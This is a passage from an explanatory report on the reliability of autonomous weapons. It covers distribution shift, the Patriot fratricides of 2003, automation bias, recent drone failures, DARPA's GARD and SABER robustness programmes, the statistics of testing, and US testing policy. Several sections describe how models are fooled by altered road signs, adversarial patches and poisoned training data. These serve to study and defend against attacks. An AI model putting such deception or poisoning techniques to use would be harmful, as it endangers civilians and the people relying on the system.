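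A typical model scores each of its labels and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. To do this it raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a model has only the labels "tank", "lorry" and "bus", and its camera picks up a combine harvester. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the three results are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the model labels the harvester a tank with 94% confidence. That figure means only that the harvester looks far more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus. The harvester may still look little like the tanks in the training images, but the model has no label for "none of these".

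ARI overstates the problem when it argues that neither the operator nor the system can flag such errors in real time. Designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images, though that check also has to be tuned on examples and may miss an image that resembles none of them.

### Deception and corrupted training data

Distribution shift happens by accident, but an enemy can look for conditions that make a model fail and create them deliberately. Popular Science describes researchers who put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, which led a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph. Other researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm identified the apple as an iPod.

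A low error rate in ordinary tests offers little protection against an enemy who causes errors deliberately. A model may be wrong about only one ordinary image in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers what causes the error can reproduce it on every vehicle, and the model might then be wrong nearly every time.

The apple would not have fooled a person, and ARI cites similar cases to argue that people should stay in or on the loop because they can recognise tricks that algorithms miss. They can do this only if they see the scene for themselves. Arthur Holland Michel, who studied data problems for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that receives false data and classifies an area as having very few civilians. Soldiers who receive only the classification might not know it was wrong or have time to check.

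An enemy could also interfere much earlier by slipping false examples into the training data, a tactic called data poisoning. ARI warns that a model trained on such data could consistently mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. If engineers test the model on images from the same corrupted collection, its wrong answers will match the wrong labels and the test won't reveal the problem. ARI's practical demonstrations involve things like road signs, so they show that deception is possible but not how often it would work in battle. But collecting images in a hurry, as American staff did for Ukraine, leaves less time to check where they came from.

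### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Human supervision can fail even when a weapon doesn't use machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service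 in 1984 the Army told crews not to use it.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was pleased with the system and kept relying on automatic mode after the war. The system was now applying rules in conditions they hadn't been written for, a problem much like distribution shift.

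The first aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew was judging a classification on a screen and had very little time to question it. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds.

Commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Patriot then shot down a US Navy F-18:

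1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it.

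Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. They had fired at what the system had classified as a missile, and ballistic missile interceptions often happen too quickly for a crew to ask higher command for permission.

The standby order had added a human step in the wrong place. Somebody now had to decide whether the launchers should be ready, when the important decision was whether this particular missile was real. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the command to prepare the launchers was also the command to fire. The order did not address false classifications or the crews' trust in them.

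Manson describes a similar trap in Afghanistan in 2001. American troops were using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unjust because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he believed the board was judging with hindsight.

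People had written Patriot's rules, so investigators could work out what had gone wrong. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". That overstates it, because Hawley could not have anticipated a standby order that commanders improvised 11 years later. But he did identify the kind of failure, and the Army ignored his warning. The Patriot incidents support the claim that the people in charge may not listen to those who foresee a failure, which is weaker than campaigners' argument that nobody can foresee how a weapon will fail.

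### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley reports that unwarranted trust in Patriot was a major contributor to both incidents. Before the war, the Army had encouraged crews to trust the system without question while reducing their training and assigning less experienced operators.

Better discipline would only partly solve this, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Each uneventful day makes checking seem less necessary. Operators who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skill needed to take over. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that it may be too much to expect anyone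 to supervise a complex system reliably.

Making the machine more reliable can therefore make its supervisors worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and its operator catches half, so 5 get through. Engineers then cut the mistakes to 2, but the operator, who now rarely sees one, catches only a tenth of them, so on average 1.8 get through. The improvement is still worthwhile, but an 80% cut in the system's mistakes has reduced those that get through by only 64%. A safety case that assumed the operator would still catch half would be too optimistic.

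A high volume of targets has a similar effect. Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's reporting for GZERO Media (2026). Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 21 people an eight-hour shift, and checking 5,000 would take about 104. With only 21 people, each target would get about two minutes. Manson also found that people had once acted at six points in the decision process. Computers have replaced them at three of those points, and people now only supervise at a fourth, although a commander still makes the final decision to strike.

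Hawley advises that crews learn through experience when they can trust a system and when to look harder. This is more difficult with learned software, because engineers who retrain a model overnight, as they did for Ukraine, may remove the mistakes its operators had learned to expect and introduce others. Even if the new model is better on average, operators can no longer rely on their experience of the old one to know where to look.

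People can also trust a machine too little. Analysts in Somalia gave up on Maven's flickering software, but after the Maven team sent someone to help them adjust it, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Hawley does not oppose automatic weapons, and he thinks a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling every shot. After the loss of the F-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for human decisions exempts time-critical defences, so it would not cover a case like the F-18.

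The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches crews to question the system's output. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Failures reported in 2025 and 2026

Several autonomous systems have failed publicly since 2025, mostly in trials. In the failures described here, boats stopped or collided and drones crashed. None involved a weapon selecting the wrong target, so they are better evidence of immature systems than of unpredictable targeting.

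In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained video of the collision, which The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel pulling it, throwing that vessel's captain into the water. Both accidents resulted from software failure and human error, according to the Reuters report in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering*. The accidents are well established, one by the video and the other by four people's accounts, but the explanation comes from a single unnamed person. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment.

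An earlier Navy exercise, in May 2025, looks more like a software failure. About 30 drone boats running software from the American company Anduril rejected their inputs and idled in the water, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post, quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of Navy personnel complaining that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. A boat that stops among other boats becomes a hazard, as the July collision showed, even though stopping is a sensible response to a fault in many machines.

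Other crashes may have been unrelated to autonomy. One of Anduril's Altius drones fell 2.4 kilometres in a test in Florida and another spiralled to the ground, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company's Ghost X helicopter drone crashed during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a faulty rotor, according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025). If that is right, the crash was an ordinary aircraft accident, though the explanation comes from the manufacturer.

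Wood would object to treating any of these as evidence against the weapons. Tests are supposed to produce failures, and a company that expects public outrage after every accident will hide its mistakes or avoid difficult tests. Later results have also been better. In 2026, a Navy drone boat ran for 192 hours off California without a crew or an escort (Shephard Media, *SOF Week 2026*, 2026), and another rescued a downed helicopter crew (Novelly, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*, 2026). However, the 192-hour run does not show that the boat can tell a warship from a ferry.

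There is less public evidence about targeting, but Manson says automatic target recognition has been unsuccessful on the drones the Pentagon hoped to use against China. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but sea spray on a lens could make them lose track of a ship, and engineers struggled to install the algorithms on different companies' drones. The system often fails and may be too unreliable to use, but its developers know about these kinds of failure.

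The war with Iran shows why early explanations of failures need care. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. While the investigation was still open, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* attributed the loss to a Patriot battery and treated it as a warning about AI. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was believed responsible. If so, the cause was more likely human misidentification.

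### Whether people make fewer mistakes

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people misidentify targets too, and that the fair question is whether people or machines do so more often. Crews operating air defences have shot down airliners as well as friendly fighters. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine three airliner shootdowns, from 1988, 2014 and 2020, alongside the Patriot incidents.

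In one of the few direct comparisons, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to figures from early 2024 in *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The software has changed since then. The percentages also don't measure how often each reported a target that was not there, which is the kind of error that kills civilians. A cautious system could miss 40% of tanks and still attack fewer civilian vehicles than a person would.

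Even a well-documented record can give very different error rates, depending on what the errors are divided by. Hawley counts the two allied aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, an error rate of 18%. But if Patriot's radars had tracked 10,000 allied flights during the invasion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the system would have fired wrongly on 0.02% of them. Someone deciding whether to trust Patriot's next shot needs the rate per engagement, while a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery needs the rate per flight.

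None of the figures above comes from a fair comparison of people and machines. Such a test would give both the same scenes, sensor data and time to decide. The scenes would contain realistic numbers of civilians and include places, weather and deceptions new to both. Researchers would count missed targets and wrongful attacks separately. They would also test people supervising the machine, because armed forces say they will use many of these weapons that way. Hawley's experience suggests that a person and a machine together can fail in ways that neither would alone.

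The results would also have to show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose 100 pilots each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target each day, independently of the others. On average they make one mistake a day, and the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that 100 drones share the same software, and on one day in 200 the conditions cause all of them to attack the wrong target. They average half a mistake a day, so by the usual measure they are twice as good as the pilots. But their mistakes come 100 at a time, and a neighbouring government that suffered 100 attacks in one day would struggle to believe they were accidental.

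## What defence robustness work does and what testing can show

Defence robustness work is meant to make a weapon's failures rarer, limit the harm they do and estimate how often they will happen. In a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) lists methods that include simulation, adversarial testing, continuous testing and "runtime assurance", in which a simple program monitors a complex one and overrides it before it breaks a limit. Each method reduces only some kinds of failure.

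### Training on varied and hostile inputs

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to train the model on more kinds of scene. Engineers can collect pictures of tanks in snow, or add fog, glare or blur to the pictures they have. They can use adversarial training against deliberate deception. A program calculates which small change to a training image would push the model furthest towards a wrong answer, and makes that change. The engineers then train the model to give the right answer for the altered image, and repeat the process many thousands of times.

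The model gets better at handling conditions and tricks that resemble those in its training. It may still fail in conditions nobody thought to include, and adversarial training can make it slightly less accurate on ordinary images. The enemy can also switch to a different trick, so a model trained to resist faint changes to an image's pixels may still misidentify a lorry with a large pattern printed on its roof.

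DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental research, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in response to tricks such as altered road signs (DARPA, 2019). According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers lacked a comprehensive theory of why machine learning is vulnerable. GARD aimed to develop that theory, build defences against broad categories of attack, and evaluate them in realistic scenarios.

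The programme produced or improved several public tools:

- Armory is a virtual testbed in which researchers run known attacks against a defence, then change the scenario to see whether the defence still works, as DARPA (2021) explains.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD, is a software library for testing models against deception, corrupted training data and attempts to steal the model or information about its data.
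- APRICOT is a collection of images for studying printed patches that fool object-detection software in real scenes.
- A set of "test dummies" from Google Research represents common ideas for building defences.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's AI office. The tools should help engineers find weak defences before soldiers rely on them. But DARPA's programme summary gives no figure for how much more robust any military system became. GARD is therefore stronger evidence that researchers can now measure the problem consistently than that they have solved it.

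### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers can add a separate check that makes a weapon hold fire when a scene differs too much from its training data. One common method turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. The check reduces confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects, such as labelling a combine harvester a tank.

The designers have to decide how unfamiliar a vehicle must look before the check screens it out. Suppose the check screens out 95% of unfamiliar vehicles and, by mistake, 5% of familiar ones. If a drone sees 100 unfamiliar vehicles and 900 familiar ones, the check screens out 95 unfamiliar vehicles and 45 familiar ones. The other 5 unfamiliar vehicles still reach the targeting software. A stricter setting would catch some of those 5 but would also screen out more enemy tanks by mistake.

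The check does not prevent mistakes about familiar-looking objects, such as a civilian lorry of the same model that the enemy's army drives. An enemy could also exploit the check by disguising tanks as something strange, so that the weapon does not attack them. That failure would endanger soldiers relying on the weapon, though not civilians nearby.

A weapon with a radio link can send a doubtful image to an operator, but without one it can only attack or hold fire. ARI argues that lost communications are both the strongest military reason for autonomy and the situation in which no person can correct a mistake.

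### Limiting where and for how long a weapon operates

A commander can make a weapon safer without improving its software. Suppose a drone mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks and encounters an average of one civilian vehicle per square kilometre per hour.

| Search | Civilian vehicles encountered, on average | Chance of mistaking at least one for a tank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 square kilometres for 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.8% |
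| 50 square kilometres for an hour | 50 | 39% |

Such limits also help against unforeseen failures, because a weapon that operates briefly in a small area is less likely to encounter something unexpected. They do not prevent mistakes inside the area or inadvertent escalation, which can follow even a strike on the right target. They also depend on accurate information about the weapon's position. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals could lead a drone outside its boundary while its software still registers it as inside.

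Limiting a weapon's operating area and time can let targets escape. A tank that drives out of the area survives, and a drone that must return after ten minutes may find nothing. Commanders under pressure will want to enlarge the area and extend the time, so it matters who has the authority to change these settings.

### Red teams and SABER

A red team plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. It looks for the worst conditions it can create, so it can find weaknesses that thousands of ordinary trials in typical conditions would miss. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and engineers can then try to fix it, but failed attacks do not prove that the system is secure. If six specialists spend a month failing to deceive a drone, an enemy with sixty specialists and a captured drone might still succeed.

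DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team for military AI that can serve as a model. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the team will assess autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said the Pentagon had no well-developed way to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems already deployed. SABER will run exercises in battlefield settings over 24 months. It will also study how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack, which researchers have explored less than single attacks.

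DARPA acknowledges that researchers have mostly tested attacks in tightly controlled conditions, often with full access to the data and the model. It says nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain "largely unknown". This limits what campaigners can infer from altered road signs, but a manufacturer cannot treat the lack of battlefield examples as proof that its drone is safe.

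Proposals for SABER were due in May 2025, so the programme should run until at least mid-2027. DARPA's programme page describes aims but no results. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the programme covers attacks on the computers running a model but excludes language models. Even if SABER succeeds completely with drones, it could still reveal little about the AI agents the Pentagon is developing to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

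### Monitoring after fielding

Monitoring means recording what a weapon does in service, comparing that with what it should have done, and testing it again when conditions change. It can reveal a gradual decline in performance, for example as an enemy repaints its vehicles. It also lets engineers correct problems that earlier tests did not cover, as American staff did when they retrained Maven's models for Ukraine.

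But monitoring usually finds a new kind of failure only after it has happened, perhaps after it has killed someone. The army also has to learn what the weapon hit, but a drone that explodes on impact may send no final image, and the wreckage may lie behind enemy lines. Rare failures also take a long time to appear. If a weapon fails once in 1,000 uses, an army that uses it 50 times a year will wait 20 years on average for the first failure, but in a major war it might use the weapon 1,000 times in a week.

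Some American military AI projects may have no monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 such projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three officials did not know whether their systems would be monitored continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The survey shows that the gap exists, but it covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, so it can't establish how common the gap is. Some of the 10 were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring.

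### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes all 3,000 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

Statisticians then look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is called the "95% upper bound". If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound.

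| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The bound does not estimate how often the weapon will fail. A weapon that passes every trial may fail far less often than the bound, or it may have passed by luck. A weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 uses has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and would then average five failures in its first 10,000 uses. A single failure during the trials would raise the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

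Testers also need to count only the trials that could have produced the kind of failure they are measuring. If civilians were present in 300 of the 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the rate of attacks on civilians when they are present is 1 in 100.

### When the assumptions behind the arithmetic fail

The calculation assumes that the trials are representative of real use, that they are independent, and that the weapon and its conditions do not change afterwards. These assumptions may not hold even in peacetime testing. If testers divide 3,000 trials equally among 20 combinations of terrain, weather and light, each combination gets 150 trials, and the upper bound for any one of them is about 1 in 50. A commander about to use the weapon in a snowy town at dusk needs that figure rather than the overall 1 in 1,000.

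The calculation does not hold against an adapting enemy, because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a certain painted pattern always fools the model but appears in only one ordinary scene in 100,000. The chance of missing it is 97% in 3,000 random trials and still 74% in 30,000. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it everywhere.

Software updates also make earlier results less useful. Once engineers retrain a model, the 3,000 clean trials are results for the previous version. Engineers can quickly run the new model on all the old test images to check whether it fails on any that the previous version got right, but this doesn't show how it handles scenes missing from those tests. Repeating the full test at 100 physical trials a day would take 30 days, so if updates arrived every month, each test would finish just as the next version appeared.

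When failures are linked, a test provides less information than its number of trials suggests. Suppose the 3,000 trials took place over 30 days, 100 a day, and the weapon fails only in certain weather. The 100 trials on any one day then provide little more information than one trial would, because they share much the same weather. The testers have about 30 independent observations, so they can rule out only conditions that cause failures on more than about one day in ten.

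Testing is still useful despite these problems. A weapon that makes 40 wrongful attacks in 3,000 trials is clearly unfit for use, whatever an enemy might do later. But tests are much better at finding bad weapons than at proving that a weapon is good enough. A military therefore cannot treat a clean test record as proof of safety, and campaigners who demand proof before any deployment are asking for something that few complex weapons, autonomous or not, could provide.

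### Physical test ranges and simulation

Simulation seems to make it possible to run enough trials, because a computer can run three million overnight. It can also include situations too dangerous to stage, such as a missile attack on a crowded port. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends combining simulation with "live, virtual, and constructive testing". In live tests people operate real equipment, in virtual tests people operate simulators, and in constructive tests simulated people operate simulated equipment.

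A simulation contains only what its designers put in, so running more trials can't reveal failures caused by a condition they left out. Suppose they leave out sea spray on the camera lens, which occurs in one real use in 200 and always makes the weapon fail. Three million simulated trials without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000, when the true rate is at least 1 in 200. Just 600 trials at sea would have a 95% chance of including spray on the lens at least once.

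Physical trials also expose problems with equipment and people, such as dirty cameras, radios that interfere with each other, and tired operators who misread screens. A simulation that tested only how Patriot's software classified radar tracks would have missed most of what led to the loss of the F-18.

Testers cannot fill a range with thousands of real civilians who behave as they would in an invasion, and they do not have the enemy's newest jammer. Companies may also learn the features of a particular range and train their models to do well there. Physical trials are often most useful for checking the simulation. If the simulator predicts 2 failures in 500 flights and the real drone fails 15 times, engineers know that the simulator is missing something, and they can stop relying on its other predictions until they find it.

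### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires many of these methods. Under the 2023 version, the Department of Defense must test weapons in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and look for unexpected behaviour. Weapons must complete an attack within the time and area their commanders intend. If they cannot, they must stop or get further instructions from an operator. After software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and each military service must monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings require more tests.

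The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, to a standard that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended attack. This flexibility is reasonable because a mistake would do more harm with some weapons than with others, but it also lets officials decide what counts as enough after they have seen the results. The directive assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which could reduce that problem if the thresholds were specific and public. Scharre (2023) noted that the 2012 version had required officials to "ensure" that weapons worked properly, and called the new wording "a softer requirement". The new wording is also more realistic, because no test can ensure that a weapon will work properly.

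The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the target type before launch. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. To judge well, a commander needs to know how the weapon will behave, and that knowledge comes largely from testing.

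Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into service. Defensive systems like Phalanx are exempt. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change too much for the earlier approval to cover it. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver provision does not mention the directive's separate section on testing. Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It has also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

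The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for AI systems that are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In November 2024 the ministry added more detailed rules, JSP 936, which require its main branches to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate levels", so both countries leave the officials who review each weapon to decide how much human involvement it needs.

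### What the January 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that puts speed first (Department of War 2026, using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* later claimed that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The public text does not support this. It does not mention human judgment or Directive 3000.09, and it cancels neither the requirement nor the directive. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

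Later events also suggest that the directive remained in force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Ordering an update would have made little sense if the January strategy had already removed the directive's central requirement. In July, Just Security still described the human-judgment standard as current policy.

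Human Rights Watch was nevertheless right to see the strategy as a threat to safeguards. The memorandum makes several changes that could weaken testing:

- It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers".
- It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law.
- It orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.
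- It tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The board may matter most. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a law, so the board appears able to waive at least some of its requirements. The memorandum doesn't explain how this fits with the directive's own rule that only the deputy secretary can waive senior reviews. The board cannot waive the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, but many programmes for cheap drones are too small to count as major.

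Supporters of the strategy can argue that slow testing also leads to deaths, because a defence still in trials cannot protect soldiers whose base is under drone attack. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth called barriers to testing and other approvals "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy also calls for continuous experiments with troops, which could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, and for faster software updates, which could fix them sooner.

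This argument is strongest when officials remove duplicated work. A separate Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells officials to reuse test data for comparable decisions. It says the services should not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Skipping the repeat review loses little information if officials recognise when a change is material. Moving a model from a desert to a town could be a material change even if nobody has altered the weapon.

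The January strategy's measures of success are more worrying. The strategy requires the AI office to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not how often it fails. It also sets a target of putting new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. A programme manager whose ranking depends on speed has a reason to stop testing as soon as the rules allow.

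The updated directive will show how far the strategy has changed weapons policy. The presidential memorandum calls for the directive to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That requirement would stop a weapon from exceeding its orders, but it alone would not require a person to judge each attack or set a standard for testing. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon what protections the new version would contain, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm during development and testing.

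### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to provide an independent check. Engineers and companies test weapons during development to find and fix faults. Operational tests come later, when ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the director approves operational test plans for major programmes, judges whether weapons have met the required standards, and sets rules for collecting data after they enter service. In December 2024 the office issued a manual for testing AI and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*.

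Five months later, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon. The cut did not end operational testing, because the armed services have their own test organisations. But the services also want the weapons, and a smaller central staff has less time to question their test results. Testing autonomous weapons properly would probably need more people, since each update and each new setting may require further trials.

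The group that helps Pentagon staff apply the principles for responsible AI is also understaffed. According to KJZZ, GAO found that the group had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the positions by February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

Congress is considering changes that could have opposing effects on the testing of autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive those rules. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems,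 with its own budget and authority over operational tests. The command's testers would know the weapons well, but they would work for the organisation responsible for getting them into use.

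## Do the concerns support robustness work or count against it?

Campaigners have good reason to welcome better testing and engineering if their main worry is that a drone will mistake a bus for a tank, but less reason if they mostly fear that governments will use force more often once machines do the fighting. A government is more likely to choose a weapon it trusts.

### How robustness affects each danger

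| Concern | What a more robust weapon would change | Bearing on robustness work |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable failure | It would attack the wrong target less often | Supports |
| Accidental escalation | It would cause fewer accidents, but a neighbour might be quicker to treat one as deliberate | Mostly supports |
| Inadvertent escalation | It would keep to its limits more reliably, but could still cross a line its commander did not recognise | Partly supports |
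| Fast reactions | Fewer false alarms would start an exchange of fire, but an exchange could still grow | Partly supports |
| Lower threshold for using force | Governments would have less reason to hold back | May count against |
| Dignity | Nothing | None |

The concern about failure is the simplest to assess. Campaigners object to weapons that attack the wrong people, so they have reason to support training on more varied scenes and tests that show where a model still fails. They also worry that nobody can foresee every failure, which limits how much a good test result should reassure anyone but doesn't justify stopping the tests.

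Escalation is more complicated because weapons that work as designed can still cause it. China's attacks in RAND's wargame were deliberate, and better software would have carried out the same attacks. In the model of two automated systems, the exchange grew though neither malfunctioned.

Robustness can nevertheless help governments keep promises to each other. Suppose two neighbours agree to keep armed drones at least 50 kilometres from each other's early-warning radars. The agreement gives little protection if false satellite-navigation signals can lead a drone 60 kilometres off course. A country that programs its defences to answer each attack with less force than the attack used also needs software that reliably keeps to that limit. But people who know what the other side cares about have to come up with such limits first.

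The threshold argument counts against robustness work, because a more reliable weapon can make a government more willing to attack. Suppose a government values an attack at 50 units and its own expected losses at 30. There is also a 10% chance that the weapon will hit a school, which would lose the government support abroad that it values at 250. The expected loss of support is therefore 25, which brings total expected losses to 55, so the government rejects the attack. If engineers then cut the chance to 1%, the expected loss of support falls to 2.5 and the total to 32.5, so the government attacks. Any one attack is now a tenth as likely to hit a school, but the risk to the school has risen from zero to 1% because the government would not have attacked before.

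Campaigners should use this argument with care, because it implies that civilians are safer when weapons are dangerous enough to deter governments from using them. That protection disappears if a government does not mind hitting a school, or wrongly believes its weapon will never hit one.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's case for research first

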